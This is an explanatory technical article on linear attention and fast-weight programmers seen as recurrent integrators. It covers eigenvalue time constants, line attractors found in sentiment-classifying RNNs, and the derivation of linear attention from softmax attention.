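# Linear attention and fast-weight programmers as recurrent integrators

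## Recurrent states, integrators and time constants

Transformers, the network design behind most large language models, use attention to relate each token (a word or part of a word) to the tokens before it. Ordinary attention stores something for every token so far. Linear attention is a variant that keeps one matrix of fixed size and adds to it at each token, which makes the layer a recurrent network, a much older design. Its closest ancestor is the fast-weight programmer of the early 1990s, in which one network changes the connection strengths of another while the input is still arriving. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) treats linear attention and fast-weight programmers as one family.

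An integrator is a quantity that adds up its inputs over time. It may hold its total indefinitely or let it decay, and the rate of decay limits how far back a model's memory can reach. Basic linear algebra is enough to measure that rate.

### From a recurrent network to independent modes

A recurrent network processes a sequence one token at a time and carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each token to the next. In the classic version the update is

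h_t = σ(A h_(t-1) + B x_t)

Here x_t is the input at token t, h_t is the hidden state, and σ is a squashing function such as tanh. The matrices A and B are learned during training and fixed afterwards. Everything the network retains about the past must fit in h_t, whose size is the same for any length of text.

Without σ the update is a linear recurrence, h_t = A h_(t-1) + B x_t. Removing σ does little harm to accuracy if nonlinear layers sit between the recurrent ones. Those layers are needed because a stack of linear operations is itself linear. Orvieto, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences*, removed the tanh from the recurrences of six-layer networks and kept the rest. Accuracy rose from 69.9% to 72.2% at classifying images fed in as a sequence of pixels, and from 43.9% to 50.4% on ListOps, a test built from deeply nested list operations.

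The linear version is also much easier to analyse, because it unrolls. Starting from an empty state,

h_t = B x_t + A B x_(t-1) + A² B x_(t-2) + …

so an input that is n tokens old enters the present state multiplied by Aⁿ. Powers of a matrix are hard to read off directly, and this is where eigenvectors help. An eigenvector of A is a direction that A merely rescales, and the eigenvalue λ is the factor. Nearly every matrix has a full set of them. In coordinates that follow the eigenvectors, the recurrence splits into separate one-number recurrences called modes:

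m_t = λ m_(t-1) + u_t

where u_t is the part of the new input that falls on that mode. The modes do not affect one another, and each multiplies an input n tokens old by λⁿ.

A small example shows why the change of coordinates is useful. Suppose two units tally the words of a restaurant review, one for praise and one for complaints. At each word, each unit keeps 90% of its own value and subtracts 10% of the other's. From a state of (3, 1), with no further input, the units go to (2.6, 0.6) and then to (2.28, 0.28). Neither value has an obvious rate of decay, but their difference stays at 2 while their sum falls by 20% each time, from 4 to 3.2 to 2.56. The modes of this network are the difference, with λ = 1, and the sum, with λ = 0.8.

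Some matrices rotate the state as well as rescaling it, and these have complex eigenvalues λ. The length of memory then depends on the magnitude |λ|. Modes with |λ| above 1 grow exponentially, so Orvieto and colleagues constrain every |λ| to be below 1 during training.

### The time constant

An eigenvalue such as 0.998 gives little feel for how long a memory lasts. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, convert it into tokens by writing the same decay in two ways. After n tokens without input a mode has shrunk by λⁿ. An exponential decay with time constant τ shrinks by e^(−n/τ). Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives n ln λ = −n/τ, and so

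τ = 1/|ln λ|

with |λ| in place of λ if the eigenvalue is complex. After τ tokens, 1/e of the original remains, or 37%. The half-life comes from solving λⁿ = 1/2, which gives n = ln 2/|ln λ| = 0.693 τ.

| Eigenvalue λ | Time constant τ (tokens) | Half-life (tokens) | Left after 100 tokens | Left after 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.5 | 3.1 | almost nothing | almost nothing |
| 0.969 (31/32) | 31 | 22 | 4% | almost nothing |
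| 0.998 | 500 | 346 | 82% | 14% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 90% | 37% |
| 1 | infinite | never halves | 100% | 100% |

When the decay factor λ is close to 1, the time constant is roughly 1/(1 − λ) tokens, so small changes in λ have a large effect on it. Raising λ from 0.998 to 0.999 doubles the time constant from about 500 to 1,000 tokens. A decay factor rounded to "1.00" could mean a time constant anywhere from about 200 tokens to infinity.

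The table assumes that λ is the same at every token, but in many recent models it varies. *Eigenvalues as a Metric for Memory Dynamics in Sequence Models* (Rickenbach, Trisovic and colleagues, 2025) shows that retention then depends on the product of the eigenvalues between writing and reading. For example, 99 tokens at 0.999 and one at 0.1 leave 9% of the original, with nearly all of the loss coming from the single token at 0.1. This holds only if the eigenvectors stay fixed while the eigenvalues change. If the eigenvectors also change, the eigenvalues at each token do not in general determine what survives.

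### Perfect integrators, leaky integrators and switches

A mode with λ = 1 is a perfect integrator, which keeps a running sum of its inputs. A mode with λ slightly below 1 is a leaky integrator, in which older contributions fade exponentially.

Suppose again that the input is the restaurant review, now 175 words long. Words 5 and 10 are favourable and count +1 each, word 170 is unfavourable and counts −1, and the rest are neutral. A perfect integrator ends at +1, a good review. A leaky integrator with λ = 0.969 ends at about −0.84, a bad review, because by the last word it retains only about half a percent of each early compliment and 85% of the late complaint. With λ = 0.999 the total is +0.70, so the verdict is good again. Whether a leak does harm therefore depends on the time constant relative to the length of the review.

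People also differ in how they weigh early and late evidence. *Linear Deterministic Accumulator Models of Simple Choice* describes experiments in which Usher and McClelland inserted a brief pulse of contrary evidence into a stream and varied its timing. Some participants gave more weight to late pulses, as expected if evidence leaks away. Others gave more weight to early pulses, and others weighed pulses about equally regardless of timing.

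A stored on/off state can last as long as a perfect integrator's memory, but it holds only a verdict, not the margin between praise and complaints. For example, a reader might settle on "good place" partway through the review and stick with it. A complaint at the end then has no effect unless it is strong enough to flip the verdict. In the terms used in *Models of attractor dynamics in the brain* (Fakhoury, Turner and colleagues, 2025), such a switch has point attractors, which are isolated states toward which nearby states move. Point attractors store discrete alternatives, while storing a graded quantity requires a continuous range of resting states.

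The longer a leaky integrator's memory, the larger its state can grow. With a constant input of 1, the state levels off at 1/(1 − λ), which is 1,000 for λ = 0.999. With random inputs of variance 1, the state's variance settles at 1/(1 − λ²), or about 500 for the same λ. In a perfect integrator, where λ = 1, both grow without limit. Orvieto and colleagues ran into this problem when they moved the initial eigenvalues toward 1 and the training loss blew up at the start. They fixed it by scaling down the input to each mode by a factor that starts at √(1 − λ²).

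### Line attractors

Neuroscientists have long used perfect integrators to model how a brain circuit could hold a graded value, and the standard form is the line attractor. Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, give a definition that covers it. Every state on the line is a fixed point, meaning that the system stays there without input. The system is neutral along the line and stable across it, so that a state pushed off the line returns. For a linear recurrence this means one eigenvalue equal to 1 and all the others smaller than 1 in magnitude. (Papers that work in continuous time write the neutral eigenvalue as 0 and the contracting ones as negative numbers.)

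The two-unit review tally satisfies both parts. Any state in which the units are equal and opposite, such as (1, −1) or (2.5, −2.5), stays the same, and a state off that line moves a fifth of the remaining distance toward it at every word. The position along the line stores one number, the balance of praise over complaint.

The neutral direction does all the integrating, while the contraction limits noise across the line. Suppose each unit picks up an independent random error of variance 1 at every word. Along the line the errors accumulate, reaching a typical size of about 32 after 1,000 words. Across the line their typical size levels off at 1.7. Without the leak and the mutual subtraction, every direction would be neutral. The network would still integrate the difference, but errors of size 32 would build up in both directions. This would not affect an output that measured only the difference,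 but any output that picked up a little of the sum would get steadily noisier.

The benefit is larger with many units. Khona and Fiete (2021), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, consider N neurons whose resting states form a K-dimensional set. The dynamics erase noise in the other N − K dimensions, leaving about √(K/N) of its original size, or one tenth for a line (K = 1) in a network of 100 neurons. They also note that a system neutral in every direction could integrate, but with no robustness to noise.

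Contraction does not correct noise along the line itself, which changes the stored value without leaving a trace. In the well-studied brainstem circuit that holds the eyes still between movements, for example, each point on the line corresponds to one eye position. Models of this circuit usually treat drift as random, but *Optogenetic perturbations reveal the dynamics of an oculomotor integrator* proposes one in which noise produces a systematic drift back toward the centre.

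The neutral direction is also easily disrupted. According to *Lyapunov theory demonstrating a fundamental limit on the speed of systems consolidation*, positive feedback in the eye circuit must be precisely tuned to offset the natural decay of neural activity. Drugs that weaken the feedback turn the circuit into a leaky integrator. If a line attractor's neutral eigenvalue falls from 1 to 0.999, it is no longer strictly a line attractor, because its only resting state is zero.

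Almost any small change destroys the line of fixed points, but Ságodi and colleagues argue that this matters less than it seems to, because the change leaves a slow manifold, a nearby line to which states still return quickly and along which they drift slowly. If a task lasts tens of seconds and the drift takes a thousand, the memory works as though the attractor were intact. This seems the right standard for trained networks, whose weights are never exactly 1, and it is the sense in which Maheswaranathan and colleagues found line attractors in networks that classify reviews. A slow mode is one whose time constant is comparable to or longer than the relevant stretch of text. An approximate line attractor needs a slow mode and much faster contraction in the other directions.

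### Softmax attention

The attention layer of a standard transformer has no fixed-size state. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, defined attention as a kind of lookup. The layer multiplies each token's input by three trained matrices to get three vectors: a key, which says where to store, a value, which is what to store, and a query, which says what to look up. At token t the layer takes the dot product of the query q_t with every key so far and divides by √d, where d is the length of the key vectors. The softmax function then turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values:

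o_t = Σ_i a_(t,i) v_i, with a_(t,i) = exp(q_t·k_i/√d) / Σ_j exp(q_t·k_j/√d)

Both sums run over tokens 1 to t. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 on three tokens give weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. If the top score rises to 6, its token gets 99% of the weight. The softmax can therefore single out one token among thousands. Its formula has no term like λⁿ that depends on a token's age, though real models add signals about position.

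A future query might match any earlier key, so the layer has to store every key and its value in a key-value cache. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) calculates the size of this cache for Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers and 8 key-value heads per layer (a head is one of several attention operations that run in parallel). Each token adds 327,680 bytes. A text of 128,000 tokens needs 42 GB, and a million tokens need 328 GB, more than twice the 140 GB that the model's weights occupy. Sharing keys and values between heads makes the cache smaller, but it still grows in proportion to the length of the text.

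Computation grows faster, with the square of the text's length. Each head compares token t with t keys, so it makes about n²/2 comparisons for a text of n tokens. Each comparison takes d multiplications, and averaging the values takes as many again. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives the total for these steps as order n²d. Some implementations avoid storing the full table of scores, but they still have to compute it.

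A recurrent layer avoids both kinds of growth. According to *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026), linear attention keeps a state matrix of about d² numbers per head instead of a cache that grows with every token. With d = 128, the matrix holds 16,384 numbers, as many as the keys and values of 64 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, the cache for one head is 2,000 times larger than the matrix. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) describes Ring-Linear-2.0, a large language model that uses such layers to get most of this saving but keeps some softmax attention.

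The layer stores everything it retains from a 128,000-token context in one matrix, which it updates as S_t = A_t S_(t-1) + k_t v_tᵀ. The eigenvalues of the transition matrix A_t determine how long each contribution lasts, and therefore what kind of integrator the layer is. They could all equal 1, they could all leak at the same rate, or a few could be slow while the rest contract.

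## Line attractors in trained recurrent networks, 1996 to 2019

Researchers found that older recurrent networks trained to weigh evidence had, roughly, a few slow modes among many fast ones. The idea began as a hypothesis about the brain. In *How the brain keeps the eyes still*, Seung (1996) reinterpreted existing data on the eye-position circuit. Seung proposed that the circuit's persistent patterns of activity form an attractive line of fixed points, and that a network could acquire such a line by learning to tune its positive feedback precisely.

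MacNeil and Eliasmith (2011), in *Fine-Tuning and the Stability of Recurrent Neural Networks*, estimate that the eigenvalue must be tuned to within 1% for the eye to drift as slowly as it does in experiments. In their model, the current through a connection fades with a time constant of 100 milliseconds. Feedback that replaces 99% of the loss lengthens this to 10 seconds, while 90% would give only one second. Too much feedback also spoils the memory by driving the stored position outward. To answer critics who doubted that a living circuit could maintain such accuracy, they simulated 40 neurons, about as many as a goldfish uses, with a learning rule that tuned the feedback using only small corrective eye movements as its error signal.

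That network was designed as an integrator. Maheswaranathan and colleagues asked whether ordinary training on a language task would produce a line attractor in networks not designed to have one.

### Four predictions about networks that read reviews

Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained four kinds of recurrent network to classify reviews as positive or negative. One was the vanilla RNN, the classic network with a squashing function. The other three have gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from its state and the current word. In the simplest, the update-gate RNN, each unit's new value is g times its old value plus (1 − g) times a new candidate value, so a gate g near 1 preserves the old value. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) and the long short-term memory network (LSTM) are more elaborate. The training data were 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 IMDB film reviews,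 and the 11,855 sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

Their main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews. The activity of its individual units looks hard to interpret, but the state as a whole varies in very few directions. Over 1,000 test reviews, the top two or three principal components (the directions in which the states vary most) explained about 90% of the variance. The states of an untrained LSTM were much more spread out. The trained network's state began near the middle of this low-dimensional space. Words like "amazing" moved it toward one end and words like "horrible" toward the other, while neutral words barely moved it.

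This looks like a line attractor, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues turned the resemblance into four predictions that could fail:

1. The fixed points form an approximately one-dimensional curve, and the curve lines up with the readout weights, the direction along which the output layer measures the state.
2. Every fixed point is attracting and marginally stable. Without input, the state goes quickly to the nearest one and then hardly changes.
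3. Near each fixed point, positive and negative words have effects on the state that are linearly separable along some direction.
4. The recurrence adds up these effects along the curve of fixed points.

### The search for fixed points

A nonlinear network has no single matrix A whose eigenvalues would settle the matter, so the analysis begins by finding the states at which the network rests. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a survey, traces the method to Sussillo and Barak. It defines a function that is small wherever the network is nearly still,

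q(h) = (1/N) ‖h − F(h, 0)‖²

where F is the network's update, the 0 stands for no input, and N is the number of units. A computer then adjusts the state h, leaving the weights alone, until q is as small as it can get. Maheswaranathan and colleagues started this search many times from states like those the network visits while reading, and accepted any result with q below 10⁻⁸. They found about 500 points for each architecture.

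These are approximate fixed points. A q of 10⁻⁸ corresponds to a typical change of 0.0001 per unit per token, or less than 0.02 over an average-length Yelp review of about 175 words.

The points lay along a curve whose main direction matched the readout weights, as predicted. The researchers also started the network in randomly chosen states and ran it without input. The change in state per step, relative to the state's size, approached zero within a few steps.

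### What each word leaves behind

Near a fixed point h*, small displacements Δh follow a linear recurrence:

Δh_t = J_rec Δh_(t-1) + J_inp x_t

The two matrices are Jacobians, or tables of partial derivatives. J_rec holds the response of each unit's next value to small changes in the current state, and J_inp the response to small changes in the input. J_rec does the job that A did in the linear network, except that it differs from one fixed point to the next. A word x read n tokens before the end of the review changes the final state by

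Σ_a λ_aⁿ r_a (ℓ_aᵀ J_inp x)

with one term for each mode a. The part in brackets is a single number, the amount of the word that enters the mode, and the left eigenvector ℓ_a determines it. The factor λ_aⁿ is the share that survives, and the right eigenvector r_a (the ordinary kind of eigenvector) is the direction in which that share moves the state.

The left and right eigenvectors can be quite different. Suppose that at each word one unit keeps its whole value, while a second passes half of its value to the first and keeps the other half. An input of 1 to the second unit gives states of (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5), (0.75, 0.25) and eventually (1, 0). The mode with λ = 1 has the left eigenvector (1, 1), because equal inputs to either unit have the same final effect, and the right eigenvector (1, 0), because the input all ends up in the first unit.

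In the LSTM, nearly all modes decayed, and only a few had eigenvalues close to 1 in magnitude. The slowest had a time constant of about 1,000 tokens, though it ranged from hundreds to thousands along the line. The next two lasted about 100 tokens, and the rest were faster. After a review of 175 words, a mode with a time constant of 1,000 retains 84% of the first word's contribution, and one with a time constant of 100 retains 17%. Two directions besides the line therefore still carry some memory across much of a review, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues allow that several slow modes probably contribute.

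For the slowest mode, the bracketed number was near zero for neutral words and had opposite signs for positive and negative words everywhere along the line. The mode's right eigenvector was also much more closely aligned with the curve of fixed points than random directions were. A positive word therefore moves the state to a neighbouring fixed point on the positive side, where it stays until the next informative word.

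The linear approximation was off by about 10% per step, and these errors accumulated, making the linearised LSTM much worse than the original at classifying reviews. A linear model trained directly on the task came within about 3% of the LSTM, so the poor result came from approximation errors rather than a need for nonlinearity.

All four architectures showed similar dynamics on all three datasets. The only exception noted was the vanilla network trained on Yelp, which had an unstable oscillation. Readers can judge how much the mechanism explains by comparing the networks' test accuracies with that of a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order.

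| Model | Yelp | IMDB | Stanford Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.37% | 88.53% | 79.74% |
| Vanilla RNN | 92.96% | 87.08% | 78.09% |
| Update-gate RNN | 95.67% | 87.96% | 77.74% |
| GRU | 95.84% | 86.86% | 80.25% |
| LSTM | 95.05% | 86.93% | 80.09% |

On IMDB, the bag-of-words model beat every recurrent network. These tasks require little more than a running total of positive and negative words, so they are a favourable place to look for integrators. The gated networks' lead of about two points on Yelp must come from something other than this running total.

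### Negation and intensifiers

Recurrent networks use word order to classify sentiment more accurately than bag-of-words models. In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) shuffled the words of the Yelp test reviews, which breaks up phrases such as "not bad". Accuracy fell by about 4%, to near the bag-of-words level.

To see how a network handles intensifiers and negators, they invented a small language in which each word has a value from −2 to 2, an intensifier doubles the value of the next word, and a negator flips the sign of the next four. The network they trained on it again had a line attractor, and "good" moved the state along it by 1. Intensifiers and negators pushed the state off the line, and from there "good" had an effect of +2 after an intensifier and −1 after a negator. The state stayed off the line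 for one token after an intensifier and four after a negator, which matches the number of words each one modifies.

The same thing happens in a GRU trained on real Yelp reviews. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo measured how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed J_inp, the network's sensitivity to the next word. "Not", "never", "very" and "definitely" were among those with large effects. Two directions accounted for 96.2% of the variance in the displacements, which decayed with average time constants of 2.6 tokens in one direction and 4.3 in the other. After ten tokens, 2% of the displacement remains in the first direction and 10% in the second. When the researchers removed the plane spanned by these two directions from the state at every step, the network no longer handled context properly but still added up good and bad words.

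The contraction toward the line suppresses noise, and the time it takes sets how long the effect of "not" lasts. A linear recurrence cannot produce this effect by itself, because its input term B x_t adds the same amount for a given input whatever the state is. The layers around it would have to handle the negation.

The GRU also gave extra weight to the beginnings and ends of reviews. Its learned starting state lay off the line, where it intensified the opening words much as "extremely" would. Each word's effect on the output started large and took about 50 tokens to settle, so the last words counted for more. Removing the emphasis on beginnings lowered test accuracy by only 0.17%, and removing the emphasis on ends lowered it by only 0.05%. Adding fading modifiers and extra weight for beginnings and ends to a bag-of-words model raised its accuracy on Yelp from 93.57% to 95.63%, which closed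 about 90% of the gap to the GRU.

### More than two classes

A network needs to track only one number to choose between good and bad. In *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020) trained networks on tasks with more classes. With three exclusive classes, adding the same amount to every score does not change which class wins, so the network needs only two numbers to track the relative scores. The states of networks that sorted news articles into three classes filled a flat, roughly equilateral triangle with one corner per class. Two modes had time constants comparable to the length of a document, and almost all the others decayed within a few tokens. Four classes gave a tetrahedron and three slow modes. In general, N classes give a simplex of N − 1 dimensions, which is a line when N = 2. Artificial datasets confirmed the pattern up to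 ten classes.

Star ratings were an exception to this rule. For five ratings, the networks used two numbers, which corresponded roughly to sentiment and intensity, instead of the four the rule predicts or the one that might seem enough for ratings ordered from bad to good. One "horrible" was not equivalent to several uses of "poor", and "okay" counted as evidence for three stars instead of as no evidence. When a text could carry either, both or neither of the labels "admiration" and "approval", the networks again had two slow modes, because each label needed a separate total.

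Simple word-count statistics of the training data predicted these dimensions, although a strong penalty on large weights could reduce them. The number of slow modes therefore depends largely on how many separate totals the task requires. Aitken and colleagues do not expect this to hold unchanged for language modelling or translation. Pure integration cannot solve those tasks, though it may still be one component of the solution.

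Integration is not universal even among classifiers. In *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026) studied networks that identify what a user is asking for, such as adding a song to a playlist. The networks' final states fell into separate regions for different requests, but their fixed points did not form the structures seen in sentiment analysis. Some were saddle points, which attract in some directions and repel in others. The number and type of fixed points varied with the network's parameters and between LSTMs and GRUs. This seems to conflict with the conclusion in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* that networks trained on the same task have the same fixed-point topology.

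### A line of fixed points or a slow manifold

Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, object that researchers choose subjectively how slowly the state must change at a point for it to count as an approximate fixed point. They also point out that linearisation is valid around true fixed points but not around approximate ones, where the state drifts even if nothing displaces it.

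Marraffa and colleagues reanalysed a well-known network of 100 units in which a context cue selects one of two sensory signals and the network judges whether that signal is positive or negative. Earlier work had described the network's dynamics as a line attractor made of slow points. Marraffa and colleagues found that, with the sensory signals off, states near the starting position approach a single stable fixed point. The supposed line attractor is a one-dimensional slow manifold, the slowest path toward that point.

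With a signal on, the manifold has two stable fixed points, one for each answer, and an unstable one between them. The signal shifts the unstable point so that the starting state falls on the side of the correct answer. The network therefore works more like a switch than a running total. A one-variable polynomial equation reproduced its behaviour with an error of about 3%.

They did not examine the sentiment networks, so whether those also drift toward a few resting states is still unknown. Maheswaranathan and colleagues got similar results with other thresholds for q, which answers part of the objection. Running the networks on many thousands of blank tokens would test the rest. On a true line, the states left by a mildly good review and a very good one would stay apart, while on a slow manifold with few fixed points, many such differences would eventually disappear.

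Over 175 words, the two accounts make nearly the same predictions. Ságodi and colleagues bound the memory error of approximate continuous attractors, based on how far the system departs from a perfect one. Some designs come closer to the ideal than others. *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* reports on networks in which each unit's activity is divided by the pooled activity of many units.

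A 2026 study found slow manifolds in networks performing a task that required remembering where to move the eyes. These manifolds consisted overwhelmingly of marginally stable points, with residual drift of 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴. The result held across different network sizes and random starting weights.

### How training creates a slow mode

None of this explains why gradient descent, the standard training method, should produce one slow mode and leave the others fast. Bordelon, Cotler and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks*, worked out the answer for a linear network that receives random noise and learns to output a leaky running total of it. The network runs in continuous time:

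dh/dt = −h + W h + u x(t)

Each unit leaks at rate 1, and the recurrent weights W supply feedback, much as in the eye circuit. An eigenvalue of W equal to 1 would cancel the leak completely, while an eigenvalue of 1 − c leaves a mode that decays at rate c.

In one simulation the target forgot at rate c* = 0.2, which calls for an eigenvalue of 0.8. The 250 units began with small random weights, whose eigenvalues clustered within about 0.2 of zero. Training first aligned the input weights with the output weights and strengthened W along their shared direction. One eigenvalue then left the cluster and moved to 0.8. From that stage on, the whole network acts as a single mode with strength p and forgetting rate c, and its error is

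L = p²/(2c) − 2p/(c + c*) + 1/(2c*)

The error reaches zero when p = 1 and c = c*. Because c appears in the denominators, performance can improve abruptly during training as c nears c*. Bordelon and colleagues call the trained network a detuned line attractor because its slow mode still leaks.

The outcome depends on the initial weights. When these were large enough that the starting eigenvalues already covered the target, the network learned by mixing its existing modes, and no eigenvalue visibly moved. Bordelon and colleagues also construct chains of units, each feeding the next, that approximate the same leaky total as closely as desired without any slow mode. The task therefore does not require a line attractor.

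The theory covers only linear networks with uncorrelated inputs, and it becomes hard to apply when the target has several time constants. With three time constants, the outlying eigenvalues repeatedly collided and separated during training. The theory still gives a reason to compare a trained network's eigenvalues with their initial values, because a slow mode may have been learned or may have been present from the start, as in the networks that Orvieto and colleagues initialised with eigenvalues near 1.

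## From fast weights to linear attention, 1991 to 2021

The networks that read reviews kept their running totals in the activity of their units. Another line of research stored short-term memory in the connections between units, as fast weights that change while a sequence is arriving. Linear attention came out of work on transformers in 2020, but its equations are nearly the same as those of a fast-weight network from 1991.

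### Weights as short-term memory

Like the line attractor, the idea began as a hypothesis about the brain. In *The Correlation Theory of Brain Function*, von der Malsburg (1981) argued that theories of the time could not express a relation between active cells, such as the fact that they represent parts of the same object. He proposed a synapse that switches quickly between a conducting and a non-conducting state, so that a temporary link between two cells could express the relation.

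Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, gave every connection in an artificial network two weights, a slow one for long-term knowledge and a fast one for temporary knowledge, and added them to get the connection's strength. Their network learned 100 random associations and then five new ones, which disrupted the old. When they retrained it on only ten of the old associations, the other 90 at first recovered nearly as well, because the fast weights temporarily cancelled the damage that the new learning had done to the slow weights.

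In Hinton and Plaut's network, the fast weights shrank by 1% after every update, which gives them a time constant of about 100 updates, so connections with leaky memory predate the fast-weight programmer. But as Irie and Gershman point out, Hinton and Plaut trained both sets of weights by the same gradient descent at different speeds, so no part of the network learned what to write into the fast weights.

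Schmidhuber (1991), in *Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links*, used two networks. At each step, a slow network reads the input and outputs changes to the weights of a fast network, which produces the system's answer. Neither network has recurrent connections, so the fast weights are the only memory. Every step is differentiable, so training can trace an error in the answer back through the fast weights to the slow network and correct the weight changes it outputs.

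Schmidhuber tried two ways of connecting the networks. The direct way gives the slow network one output for every fast weight. If the fast network has 128 inputs and 128 outputs, that comes to 16,384. The cheaper way needs only 256, one for each input and each output of the fast network. The weight from input a to output b then changes by the product

Δw_ab = s_a s_b

where s_a and s_b are the slow network's two corresponding outputs. The table of all such products is the outer product of two vectors. For example, the outer product of (1, 2) and (3, 4) has the rows (3, 4) and (6, 8). Storing a pair of patterns as an outer product was already an old technique, but earlier associative memories stored patterns that someone supplied. Here the slow network had to learn which patterns to pair.

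Fast weights were attractive as storage because networks usually have many more weights than units. The 1992 journal paper *Learning To Control Fast-Weight Memories* states in its abstract that a recurrent network of that period needed a whole unit to hold a piece of information over time, whereas a single weight might be enough.

Klaus Bergner, a student, ran the two experiments in the 1991 paper. In one, the system watched a stream of events A, B and C and had to switch its output on at the first B after the most recent A, however long the gap. It learned this within 300 time steps with the direct connection and within 800 with the outer product. The other experiment simulated a car owner who parks in one of three slots, sees the slot's name for one step, and leaves for a random length of time while irrelevant inputs vary. At random moments the system had to report where the car was. With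 the direct connection it learned to do so within 6,000 steps, by forming a strong temporary link between the question and the right slot.

These fast weights were not yet integrators. After adding each change, the system squashed the result back into the range from 0 to 1:

w(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 (w(t−1) + Δw(t) − 0.5)))

Without input (Δw = 0), a weight has three resting values, at about 0.007, 0.5 and 0.993, and the middle one is unstable. A weight left at 0.6 goes to 0.73, then 0.91, and soon settles near 0.993. Each fast weight was therefore a switch with two point attractors. This suited both tasks, which required storing whether an event had happened or which slot was occupied, not how much of something had accumulated.

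### Ba and colleagues' decaying memory

Ba, Hinton and colleagues (2016), in *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past*, used a fast-weight matrix that really does accumulate, with a leak. They added it to a recurrent network with hidden state h:

A(t) = λ A(t−1) + η h(t) h(t)ᵀ

Here A is the memory itself, not a transition matrix. The hidden state serves as both key and value. In most of the experiments, the decay λ was 0.95 and the writing strength η was 0.5, both set by hand and not changed by training. A decay of 0.95 gives a time constant of 19.5 steps, so the memory is of the recent past.

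To compute its next state, the network forms a preliminary state h from the new input and the previous state. It then multiplies h by the fast weights, adds the result to its input, and recomputes h, repeating this a few times. Unrolling the recurrence shows what the multiplication does:

A(t) h = η Σ_i λ^(t−i) h(i) [h(i)·h]

The term in square brackets is a single number, the dot product of a past state with the present one. Multiplying the present state by the matrix therefore gives a sum of the past states, each weighted by its similarity to the present state and discounted for age. Ba and colleagues recognised this as a form of attention. They used the right-hand side in their simulations because, for short sequences, a list of past states takes less computation to handle than a full matrix.

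Their first test was a lookup task. Given a string such as c9k8j3f1??c, the network had to output 9, the digit that followed c. With 20 hidden units, an LSTM got 60.8% of answers wrong and the fast-weight network got 1.8% wrong. With 50 units the error rates were 1.85% and zero, and with 100 units neither network made errors. A network of H units can hold H numbers in its activity and H² in its fast weights, which explains why the advantage is greatest in small networks. The task is a weak test of the leak, though, because in a string this short the first digit still has about two thirds of its original weight when the query arrives.

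Ba and colleagues also noted that neural activity fades within about 10 milliseconds unless some attractor sustains it, while long-lasting synaptic change takes minutes to hours. Working memory needs to hold information for intermediate periods, from about 100 milliseconds to minutes. The line attractor does this with precisely tuned feedback. Ba and colleagues pointed to evidence that the brain also, and perhaps mainly, does it with short-lived changes at the synapses.

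### Taking the query out of the sum

Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, arrived at a matrix memory from the opposite direction. They started with a transformer's growing list of keys and values and looked for a way to avoid storing it. Their derivation begins by writing attention with a general similarity function:

o_t = Σ_i sim(q_t, k_i) v_i / Σ_j sim(q_t, k_j)

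Both sums run over tokens 1 to t. Choosing sim(q, k) = exp(q·k/√d) gives ordinary softmax attention. Any other function that is never negative still gives a weighted average of the values, so the exponential is only one option. Katharopoulos and colleagues chose a similarity of the form

sim(q, k) = φ(q)·φ(k)

where φ is a fixed function, called a feature map, that transforms the query and each key separately before they meet in a dot product. Substituting it gives

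o_t = Σ_i (φ(q_t)·φ(k_i)) v_i / Σ_j φ(q_t)·φ(k_j)

The transformed query φ(q_t) now appears in every term and is the same in all of them. In the numerator, each term is a number times the vector v_i. Matrix multiplication is associative, meaning that the grouping of the factors does not matter, so the same term can be written as a matrix times the query:

(φ(q_t)·φ(k_i)) v_i = (φ(k_i) v_iᵀ)ᵀ φ(q_t)

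The query then comes out of both sums:

o_t = (Σ_i φ(k_i) v_iᵀ)ᵀ φ(q_t) / ((Σ_j φ(k_j))·φ(q_t))

What remains inside the sums depends only on keys and values. The layer can compute these sums before it knows the query, and one more token simply adds one more term to each. With S_t for the sum of outer products and z_t for the sum of transformed keys, the whole layer becomes

S_t = S_(t-1) + φ(k_t) v_tᵀ

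z_t = z_(t-1) + φ(k_t)

o_t = S_tᵀ φ(q_t) / (z_t·φ(q_t))

with S_0 and z_0 equal to zero. This is a recurrent network whose hidden state is a matrix and a vector. Softmax attention does not allow the same step because it takes the exponential after the query has met each key, and so it needs the individual keys.

Katharopoulos and colleagues chose a φ that replaces each component x with x + 1 if x is positive and eˣ otherwise. The result is always positive, so the weights are too. Replacing negative components with zero would also have kept the weights nonnegative, but no gradient would then pass through those components during training.

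### Why an exact softmax needs an infinite state

It is natural to ask whether some cleverer φ would reproduce the softmax exactly. Leaving out the factor √d, the exponential is an infinite series:

exp(q·k) = 1 + q·k + (q·k)²/2 + (q·k)³/6 + …

Each term can be split into a part that depends on the query and a part that depends on the key. With two-component vectors, for instance,

(q·k)² = (q₁², √2 q₁q₂, q₂²)·(k₁², √2 k₁k₂, k₂²)

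so the squared term needs three features. With 128 components it needs 8,256, and the cubed term needs 357,760. As the series never ends, φ must have infinitely many components, and S_t infinitely many rows.

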